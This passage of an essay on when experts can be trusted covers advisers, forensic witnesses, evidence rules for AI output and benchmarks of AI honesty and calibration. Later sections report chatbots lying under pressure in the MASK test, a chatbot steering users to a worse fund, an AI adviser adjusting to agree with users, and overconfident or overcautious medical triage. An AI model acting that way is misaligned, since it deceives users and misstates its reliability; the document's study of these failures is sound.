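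The advisers may have believed in their own advice rather than knowingly putting their fees first. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero tested this in "The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors" (2021) by looking, as Levitt and Syverson had, at what experts do for themselves. Canadian advisers invested their own money much as they told clients to. They traded often, chased returns and bought expensive managed funds, and they continued to do so after leaving the business, when they no longer had clients to persuade.

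Many of these advisers, then, were probably honest but wrong. The client loses the same amount whether his adviser is mistaken or dishonest, but the remedies differ. Paying advisers a flat fee, for example, would remove the temptation to mislead clients but would not correct the advisers' false beliefs. Telling the client about the commission would not help him much either, even if he discounted for it better than the guessers in the coin-jar experiments did. Financial interest may still have played a part earlier, if firms that depend on fees hire and train people who believe in expensive funds.

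### Witnesses for one side

A lawyer who wants an expert witness can contact several and hire the one whose opinion suits the case. Waters and Gobet note that experts therefore routinely contradict each other in court. The lawyers may have found experts who already disagreed, so these contradictions don't show that being hired changes an expert's opinion.

For "Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?" (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They randomly told some experts that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Each expert briefly met a lawyer who played the part of counsel for that side, then scored the offenders on two standard instruments for judging the risk of reoffending.

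Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap was up to 0.85 standard deviations on the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires assessors to judge such things as how far an offender lacks remorse. It was smaller on the other instrument, which mostly counts facts such as age and previous convictions. One would expect this pattern if the experts resolved doubts in favour of whoever was paying them, probably without noticing.

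The experts had been assigned to a side at random, so neither the lawyers' choice of witness nor differences in training can explain the gap. The comparison can't show which group was more accurate, because nobody has a correct score for remorse. The gap may be larger in real cases, where the lawyer chooses the witness and works with them for weeks, and the witness may hope for more work.

### Hair comparison

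For decades, FBI examiners used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects. A careful examiner could say that two hairs looked alike or clearly differed, but not how many other people had similar hair, because nobody had collected that data.

In 2015 the FBI and the Justice Department published the first results of a review of FBI examiners' testimony about hair evidence, done with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The review concentrated on cases from before 2000, when DNA testing of hair became routine at the FBI. Examiners had given hair evidence that counted against the defendant in 268 trials, and the reviewers found statements that went beyond the science in 257 of them (96%). Of the 28 examiners reviewed, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports.

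The reviewers looked for three kinds of overstatement. Some examiners claimed that a hair came from the defendant and nobody else. Some put a probability on a match, although no data supported one. Others cited the number of hairs they had compared in their careers as a measure of how likely they were to be right.

The appeal to experience fails for the reason Kahneman and Klein give. After each comparison, the examiner learned at most whether the jury had convicted, and the jury had heard her evidence. If she had wrongly linked a hair to an innocent man, his conviction would have looked to her like confirmation, so she could compare ten thousand hairs without discovering a mistake.

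DNA testing eventually gave hair examiners the feedback they had lacked. In 2002, FBI scientists Max Houck and Bruce Budowle published DNA tests on 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a particular person under the microscope, and found that nine of them, or 11%, came from somebody else. The method was therefore informative, and an examiner who said "these hairs look alike, and roughly one such match in nine has turned out to be wrong" would have been a useful witness. That figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on which hairs the police send in and the DNA test couldn't tell maternal relatives apart.

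### Which experts leave a record

The 2015 review counted overstatements, not wrongful convictions, and some of the defendants in those cases were certainly guilty on other evidence. It also concentrated on trials in which the hair evidence hurt the defendant. When an examiner reported that two hairs didn't match and so helped clear a suspect before he was charged, there was no trial testimony to review.

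Other records have similar gaps. Courts mostly hear experts in cases where the two sides couldn't agree, so questions that any competent expert would answer the same way rarely reach a jury. If the neighbour had sent the man with the headache straight to hospital, its files would have recorded a patient who arrived in time, with no mention of her. Klein's studies are biased towards success instead, because he sought out people with a reputation for skill and asked them about difficult incidents, and a fire commander is more likely to remember a hunch that saved his crew than one that came to nothing. We can learn from these records how experts go wrong and under what conditions, but not how often an ordinary expert gives an ordinary inquirer a bad answer.

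### What a court requires of an expert

Federal courts in the United States have to decide in advance whether a jury should hear an expert at all. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence first requires that the witness be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls her must then show that four further things are more likely than not:

- her specialised knowledge will help the jury or judge;
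- her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The rule treats expertise and dependability as separate questions. The FBI's hair examiners would easily have qualified as experts. But if an examiner told the jury that a hair could only be the defendant's, her testimony should have failed the rule's last requirement, because no application of her method could support that conclusion.

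Judges haven't always applied the rule this strictly. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had left the requirements for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided them before admitting the testimony. The judiciary therefore amended the rule in 2023 to spell out the "more likely than not" standard. The official note to the amendment also warns against experts, particularly forensic witnesses, claiming more than their method supports.

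Rule 702 covers competence and part of awareness of limits. Its requirement that the testimony help the jury is slightly relevant to fit. The rule doesn't directly test candour or whether experts favour the side that pays them. Courts rely on cross-examination and the other side's expert to test those, which helps only if jurors can tell which of two confident people to believe. Waters and Gobet report the psychologist Harald Mieg's view that the most effective expert witnesses are those who communicate their opinion well, perhaps with great confidence, and not necessarily those who know most or are most likely to be right.

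### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it has a gap when the specialised opinion comes from a machine. An expert who uses an AI system to reach her conclusion has to show that the system is reliable. But a police officer might run a photograph through facial-recognition software and tell the jury whose name came up. He isn't offering an opinion of his own, and he may have no idea how the software works. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, says Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover such a witness, who merely "pressed the button".

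The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the four requirements to machine output whenever a human expert would have had to meet them. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, gives the committee's example of a patient in a malpractice case who offers an AI diagnostic report to show that his doctor missed something. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public had until February 2026 to comment.

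Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem yet that needed a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors were already using such evidence. Some said AI output should never reach a jury without an expert to explain it. Others thought unbiased tests of a system's accuracy could be enough, which would treat the system much as people treat a thermometer.

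In May 2026 the committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new draft is limited to artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The side offering the evidence would have to notify the other side. The draft keeps Rule 702's four other requirements but drops the one about qualification. A machine has no degree or years in practice, so the judge would have to assess directly whether its answers are reliable.

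No such rule is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee planned an October symposium on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving gradually towards shelving the project.

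The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead fill the gap by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. If a person had told the officer so, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out. Furman gives a reason to think hearsay law fits badly here. The law's remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

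Hearsay law already has exceptions for statements that are likely to be reliable, such as a company's routine records, even though the speaker isn't in court to be cross-examined. Bellin thinks judges could use the same framework to decide which AI statements a jury should hear. They would still need evidence of how often a given system is right on the kind of question at issue, which the officer who typed in the question can't provide.

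## Studies of how people judge whom to believe

A juror who hears two qualified witnesses contradict each other has to choose between them without knowing their subject. The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that it needn't be, and looks for evidence a novice could use to choose between experts. The novice can't rely on his own opinions about the subject, because he either has none or has no confidence in them.

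### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman considers the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a crack in a house wall is dangerous. The owner can seldom assess their arguments directly, because that requires knowing whether the premises are true and how well they support the conclusions. Goldman thinks the owner can still learn something indirectly from how the debate goes. If one engineer answers every point the other raises, and the other can't answer hers, the best explanation may be that she knows more. Quick, smooth replies might also suggest this, but skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give such replies without knowing much.

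The owner might ask a third engineer, who agrees with her. How much this helps depends on a ratio, by which the owner should multiply his odds that she is right:

probability that the third engineer agrees if she is right ÷ probability that he agrees if she is wrong

Suppose one expert agrees with another. Goldman measures how much his agreement adds by dividing the chance that he would agree if she were right by the chance that he would agree if she were wrong. If he believes whatever she believes, the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if he adopts her opinion 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. If he checks for himself, and would agree with her 80% of the time when she is right but only 20% when she is wrong, the ratio is 4. A few experts who check things for themselves can therefore outweigh a larger group who take their opinions from a leader. Goldman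 wouldn't want a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

He treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners award degrees to candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. If a field is wrong about something, its best students will probably be wrong about it too.

Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may also have chosen to fund research on the more promising drugs. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect.

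Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, but he asks how a novice who can't answer questions in the expert's field can tell whether she answered them correctly. He answers that a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day, anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what will fix it but can tell whether it works after the repair. Once novices have identified some experts this way, they have reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

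A layperson can usually find out an expert's credentials and obvious financial interests, but these are weak evidence about whether the expert is right on a particular question. Track records are better evidence, but a juror has no way to get them for the witnesses in a trial. For some experts, nobody has a track record to consult. Outsiders could not check the claims of the FBI's hair examiners, for example, until DNA testing became available.

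### Anderson's more hopeful criteria

In "Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony" (2011), Elizabeth Anderson argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge scientific testimony well enough for public debate. She suggests first checking whether a speaker has relevant expertise, on a scale from laypeople to leading researchers in the field, and then looking for evidence of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. She also asks whether the speaker is epistemically responsible, which means answerable to evidence and criticism. Someone who avoids peer review, or keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it, fails this test. Finally, she checks whether the people who meet these criteria agree with each other. Anderson applies the criteria to global warming and finds that a layperson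 can reach a clear verdict.

Her criteria require much less than understanding the science. A reader who knows no physics can notice that somebody has ignored a published refutation. This is Goldman's indirect evidence from argument, but it is easier to use because the argument is in writing and other people have commented on it.

These tests work best on questions that many researchers have studied in public. The owner of the cracked wall won't find published research on it, and two honest, responsible engineers who disagree would both pass. Diederik Stapel, the psychologist who invented his data, would also have passed before 2011, because he published in peer-reviewed journals and his colleagues respected him.

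People also don't always apply such criteria in the order Anderson recommends. For "Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus" (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans a description of a scientist with excellent credentials and varied which side he took on a disputed issue such as climate change. People were much more likely to accept him as an expert when his conclusion suited their own cultural and political values. Judging experts by their conclusions doesn't help someone who wants to learn from them whether those conclusions are true.

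### What people look for in experts

Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme (2015) developed a questionnaire, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, to measure how laypeople judge an expert they come across online. Readers rate the expert on scales between opposite words, such as competent and incompetent or honest and dishonest. The ratings fall into three groups: expertise, integrity and benevolence. These overlap with competence, candour and the goodwill that Annette Baier thought essential to trust. The inventory has no items on whether the expert knows her limits or gives answers the reader can use.

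In a later experiment, Hendriks and her colleagues had people read a scientist's blog post about his own study. Either he revealed a flaw in the study himself, or another scientist pointed it out. Readers judged him to have more integrity and benevolence when he revealed it himself. Admitting a flaw can therefore help readers recognise an honest expert.

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions about scientists in general, in "Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society across 68 Countries". Almost 72,000 people answered, on scales from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.62, moderately high, but it varied by dimension:

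| Dimension | Average score | Share of people who agreed with one statement |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% thought scientists qualified to do important research |
| Integrity | 3.57 | 57% thought most scientists honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% thought most scientists concerned about people's wellbeing |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% thought scientists pay attention to others' views |

Evidently, people don't assume that someone who knows a lot will also be honest or listen to them. But the survey can't show whether their opinion of scientists is right, since nobody has measured scientists' honesty on the same scale. A patient also can't use an opinion about scientists as a group to decide which of two specialists to believe.

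Confidence has a good deal of influence on which person people believe, though they can learn to discount it. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge two witnesses, one who was sure of everything and one who admitted being unsure about a minor detail. At first, people found the more confident witness more credible. But when both turned out to be wrong about the detail, people preferred the one who had been unsure of it. They considered how well each witness's confidence matched their accuracy once they could see it, but without the correction they would have gone on believing the wrong person.

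### Children who choose between accurate and kind informants

Three- and four-year-olds can favour people who have been right before, even if, as Thomas Reid thought, children begin by trusting everyone. Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris (2004) showed children of these ages one person who named familiar objects, such as a ball, correctly and another who named them incorrectly. When the two later gave different names for an unfamiliar object, children who had noticed which person was right tended to use the name that person gave. This is Goldman's method of track records, which works here because the children already knew the names of the familiar objects.

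In "When Do Children Trust the Expert?" (2013), Asheley Landrum, Candice Mills and Angie Johnston tested how preschoolers weigh expertise against kindness when deciding whom to believe. The children heard conflicting claims from two people, only one of whom had relevant expertise. Five-year-olds were better than three-year-olds at siding with the right expert. But when the researchers described that expert as mean and the other person as nice, many children chose the nice person, even when that person had no expertise at all.

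A child might have good reason to doubt a mean person, who could be trying to trick her. But the children in Landrum's experiment also thought the nice person knew more, and kindness isn't evidence of knowing about a subject. In 2020, Yu Tong, Fuxing Wang and Judith Danovitch combined many experiments on children's trust and found that from about the age of four, children generally put knowledge ahead of social qualities when the two conflict. Landrum's results may therefore reflect how strongly her stories emphasised meanness, but they still show that a pleasant manner can affect judgements of competence.

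### Saying you trust AI, and doing what it advises

In research on AI advice, stated trust is different from reliance, which is how far the advice changes what people decide. In medicine, likewise, a patient may say in a survey that she trusts her doctor but never take the tablets, while another may complain about doctors and take every one. Neither trust nor reliance alone shows whether the tablets were right for the patient, or whether people rely on AI advice more when it is correct, which is what matters for reaching true answers.

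International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* describes a survey by Britain's financial regulator of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it. More of them said they trusted AI tools (56%) than television and radio (47%) or social media influencers (29%). Most knew that AI can be inaccurate, yet 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on what it told them. About a third thought they could get official compensation if acting on AI advice turned out badly. They apparently assumed that somebody would be held responsible for the advice, but general-purpose chatbots are not regulated.

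People's stated trust in an adviser is a poor guide to how much they rely on its advice. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes three experiments by the psychologists Musso and Kappes of City St George's, University of London, in which more than 1,250 people could win or lose real money. Beforehand, most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a human than from AI. They then made a provisional investment, received advice from a human or AI adviser chosen at random, and could change the amount. The AI's advice influenced them about as much as a human's. People who distrusted AI more had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less than it influenced others.

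Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice seems useful. The experiments didn't test whether the advice was good, so the participants may have been right to ignore their own prejudice.

In a study by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human one, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no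 advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence that AI advice had no effect was weak, so it may have slightly reduced donations.

The donations may have been similar partly because the advisers said similar things. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the model directly what to do with the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, it seems to have adjusted to what each person was already inclined to do. People who felt that their adviser had agreed with them also tended to find the adviser less manipulative, whether it was human or AI. If people trust an adviser partly because it agrees with them, a high trust rating may only mean that the advice had little effect.

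The question of how much to give to charity has no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether people rely on AI at the right times. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with correct answers, on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

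When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the unhelpful assistant 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues don't regard as real. Participants usually began by trusting the assistant and lost trust only if they saw it make mistakes. In another of the experiments, which included feedback, participants relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% to 65%), and a good record increased reliance on the AI more than on the humans.

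The questions were deliberately hard. In a trial run, people got fewer than half right, even though each question had only two options, so the participants had little knowledge to help them catch a bad argument. A nurse asking about a drug she gives every day would presumably do better. But these results support Goldman on the questions where people most need advice, which are those they can't answer themselves, and a track record helps only people who eventually find out the answers.

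Knowing about an adviser's interests may not help much either. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds tracking the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. The people guessing the value of coins in a jar did discount a conflicted adviser's figure, but not by enough.

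### When physicians check the citations

A citation seems to get around the novice's problem by letting him check the source himself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works for people with relevant training. They built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to the sources it found. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

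CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. To find out how the citations affected how much they relied on CORA, Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Who was right at first | Did the physician think a citation supported CORA? | Cases | Physician ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Yes | 121 | 77% |
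| CORA | No | 50 | 34% |
| Physician | Yes | 23 | 35% |
| Physician | No | 25 | 92% |

A physician who saw a supporting citation was therefore far more likely to accept correct advice, but also far more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues had asked the physicians to judge whether a source supported CORA's answer regardless of whether they thought the answer correct, which is hard to do. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read the source more generously, so the citation may not have caused her to change her answer. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 cases. An experiment that showed physicians the same advice with and without its sources would better test whether citations change their answers.

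The table also shows that citations were a weak sign that CORA was right in disagreements, when physicians most needed a reliable one. The physicians found a supporting citation in 71% of the disagreements where CORA was right and in 48% of those where it was wrong, so finding one should have multiplied the odds that CORA was right by only about 1.5.

The drop from 92% to 35% doesn't mean that the physicians trusted CORA too much overall. The counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of the cases, so physicians who accepted all of them would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved. They lost 17 right answers by accepting bad advice and missed 61 by rejecting good advice. In more than half of those 61 cases, the physician had found no supporting citation for CORA's correct answer. These were exam questions, though, and a doctor with a real patient can see things that a written case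 leaves out.

### Signs that cost almost nothing to produce

People learned to judge advice by signs such as fluency, detail and references when it came from other people, who have to work to produce them. Suppose that nine in ten careful advisers give relevant references, but only two in ten careless ones do, because finding references takes an afternoon. A careful adviser is then 4.5 times as likely as a careless one to give references. If software can add plausible references to any answer in seconds, nearly all advisers will give them, and the ratio will fall towards 1. References will then no longer be what Craig calls an indicator property, even though they look the same as before.

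Length and polish are also weaker evidence of reliability in a chatbot than in a person. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote about 65. A person who types 525 words to a stranger has at least made some effort, but a chatbot can write as much about a subject on which it is unreliable. Length can mislead even among humans, as it did the Word Scramble players who mistook quantity of advice for quality. A user who asks a chatbot the same question five times may get five matching answers, but if they share the same error, the repetitions add no more support than the guru's followers add by repeating his view.

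Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, make a similar case about the reasoning that many AI systems display. Before answering, these models generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, which often improves the answer. This text may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, and users often see only a summary of it or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues argue that such displays make a system look like a thinker, and that people who also believe AI is cleverer than they are will then defer to it. They offer this as an argument rather than an experimental result, and conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons at all.

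That goes too far. If a chatbot shows how it calculated a mortgage payment, the borrower can check each line with a calculator. The calculation supports the answer even if the model reached it some other way, because the borrower is judging the argument directly. Lack and colleagues' worry applies when a user can't follow the steps and treats their orderly appearance as a sign of expertise. That appearance is what Goldman calls indirect evidence, and it supports the answer only to the extent that sources that seem to reason well tend to be right.

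Citations can likewise serve either purpose, depending on whether anyone reads them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. The dermatologists did look at the sources. On questions where most of them found a supporting citation, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the others. A citation therefore still gives some reason to trust an answer if a competent person has checked it, but most users aren't dermatologists and are unlikely to check.

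A good track record is harder to fake, since the answers have to be right. But a track record is a less useful guide for chatbots than for people. A patient who has learned over ten years that her doctor is careful can reasonably expect him to stay careful. A company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year without changing the chatbot's name, so a user's experience with the old model may not apply to the new one. Few users could assess each new model themselves, especially on questions whose answers they never learn, so they need someone else to test it on questions like theirs.

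## Tests of AI models for honesty, restraint and consistency

A testing firm can ask a new model far more questions than any one user could, and it can choose questions whose answers it already knows. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this with a test of factual recall in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. The highest-scoring model on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly. That score came after Artificial Analysis (2026) made the test harder in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy for models. One person would be unlikely to score as well in so many fields.

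Leading models are therefore competent on a very wide range of factual questions. Testers can check some of the other conditions for a dependable source, such as candour, without involving users.

### Lying under pressure

A chatbot may give a false answer because it lacks the right one, or because something in its instructions favours the false answer even though it has the right one. Many tests of "honesty" count both as errors, so a model with more knowledge looks more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases.

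Most of their 1,500 test items concern facts that anyone can look up, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. In the others, the instructions give the model the fact privately. For a fact that anyone can look up, the testers find out what the model "believes", which here means only what it answers consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. They ask a neutral question three times and, if the fact is a yes-or-no matter, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They also give the model a prompt, written by a person, in which a false answer would be useful to somebody. Another AI model then works out which version of the fact each response commits to, and a program makes two comparisons:

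- if the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model has lied;
- if the belief differs from the truth, the model is inaccurate.

Suppose the poverty rate is 11.4%, and a model consistently gives that figure but writes "below 5%" when asked to draft a press statement for a government that wants to look good. The model has lied, even though its usual answer is accurate. A model that consistently says 14%, including in the press statement, is honest but inaccurate.

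Ren and colleagues tested whether 30 models would state their beliefs plainly under pressure. None of the models whose results they show did so in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of its responses and Grok 2 in 63%, and most other leading models of the time fell in between. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

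Part of that second correlation may come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't lie under this definition, and smaller models had consistent beliefs less often. For example, if two models each lie on half of the items they have beliefs about, a model with beliefs about 60% of the items will lie on 30% of them all, while one with beliefs about 90% will lie on 45%. The results show fairly clearly that more knowledge didn't make models more honest, but they are weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

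Another possible objection is that many of the prompts test obedience more than deceit. Some ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, and others give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. But users cannot see such instructions, and the bank customers whom a chatbot steered towards the worse fund lost out whether one calls the chatbot dishonest or obedient. A more serious limitation is that MASK detects only false statements. Candour also requires disclosing what matters, and a chatbot that behaved like the mechanic who mentions only the expensive repair would pass.

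Later models do much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* ranks models by how often they did not lie on 500 of the test's private items. Scores range from about 42% to about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with extended reasoning, compared with 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. Size still doesn't seem to be the reason, because Claude Opus 4, the larger model of the same generation as Sonnet 4, scored 88%. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72% to 82%, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored about the same at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. These scores, all from models released in 2025 or earlier, suggest that honesty under pressure depends largely on how a company trains its models.

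Instructions also affect a model's honesty. When Ren and colleagues added a line telling two small, older models to be honest and truthful, the models' honesty rose by 12 and 9 percentage points.

The ranking counts an evasive answer as not lying. Evasion is better than lying, but it leaves the inquirer without an answer. Scale Labs reports that models evaded or had no clear belief in about 25% to 35% of cases. If that also holds for a model that scores 96%, the model plainly said what it "believed" only 61% to 71% of the time.

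### Guessing when the answer is missing

Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The lowest rate the company lists is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

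Suppose one model can answer 70 questions in a hundred and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 30. It gives about 18 wrong answers, so 80% of its answers are right. Another model can answer only 55 but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the other 45. It gives about two wrong answers, so 97% of its answers are right. (The figures of 70 and 55 are invented.) Someone who can't check the answers can rely on the second model far more safely, although it knows less.

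Out of 100 questions, the first model answers 70 correctly and 18 wrongly, and leaves 12 unanswered. The second answers 55 correctly and 2 wrongly, and leaves 43 unanswered. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two are about equally useful, because subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives 52 for the first and 53 for the second. The first model is better for finding a forgotten film title that the user will recognise when he sees it, while the second is better for checking the dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

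AI models' accuracy is largely separate from how often they guess. Artificial Analysis gives each model a net score, the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. Its guessing rate, the share of the questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining, is therefore about 57%. That is roughly the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's, though Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has a rate of only 8%. A low rate is not impressive by itself, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. But a low rate doesn't require ignorance, since Gemini 4 Argon's is 4% and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that it matched GPT-6 Astra on the company's overall index when Google launched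 it in September.

Companies can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. (Those figures come from the older, easier set of questions, so the later 59% doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse.)

Published rates also depend heavily on what the tester divides by. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51%. The two organisations can't have been measuring the same thing. Claude Fable 5.2's wrong answers are about 12% of all the questions, 13% of the answers it gives and 57% of the questions it fails to get right, and a company could truthfully advertise any of these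 figures. An inquirer mostly needs the 13% figure, because it gives the chance that an answer he receives is wrong.

A model that answers a question could still warn the user that it is unsure. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had each chatbot read messages based on 112 invented psychiatric cases, choose one of four levels of urgency and rate its own confidence. The chatbots rated their confidence high 95.6% of the time. They missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), all with high confidence. They were wrong about nearly half of all the cases, so a high rating was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

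The cases were not easy, and clinicians who rated them agreed on the level only 63% of the time. But that is a reason for a source to express less confidence, as the doctors who gave pneumonia a 90% chance should have done.

### Asking again

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question because they choose their words partly at random. Small changes in the question's wording can also affect their answers. Such inconsistency makes a source hard to depend on even if it is right on average, as with a thermometer that reads 37°C one minute and 39°C the next.

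A model's average score doesn't show how much its answers vary between tries. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, asking again won't change the result. If instead it has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, its chance of getting a given question right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, 45 real cases from people who had described their symptoms online. They asked each model ten times whether each person needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or no doctor at all. The most accurate model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no more accurate overall. Nearly all the errors were overcautious, and most involved people who could safely have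 stayed at home.

GPT-3.5 gave the wrong advice all ten times in 49% of cases and was inconsistent in 11%. A much later model, o4-mini-high, was wrong every time in only 9% of cases but inconsistent in 44%. The later model was better, since it gave the right advice at least sometimes in most cases, but a user who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is right. GPT-4.5 was perfectly consistent, but in some cases it was wrong every time, and a user who asked again to check would only have become more confident in the mistake.

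Kopka and colleagues tried to fix this by asking ten times and taking the most common answer, and average accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. Taking the most common answer helps when errors point in different directions, but these models shared a bias towards caution, which repeating a question doesn't remove. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers improved accuracy by four points. However, that rule is dangerous, because a single miss in ten tries would be enough to keep a patient with an emergency at home. The test included only two emergencies, and GPT-5 missed them in two or three of its 20 tries.

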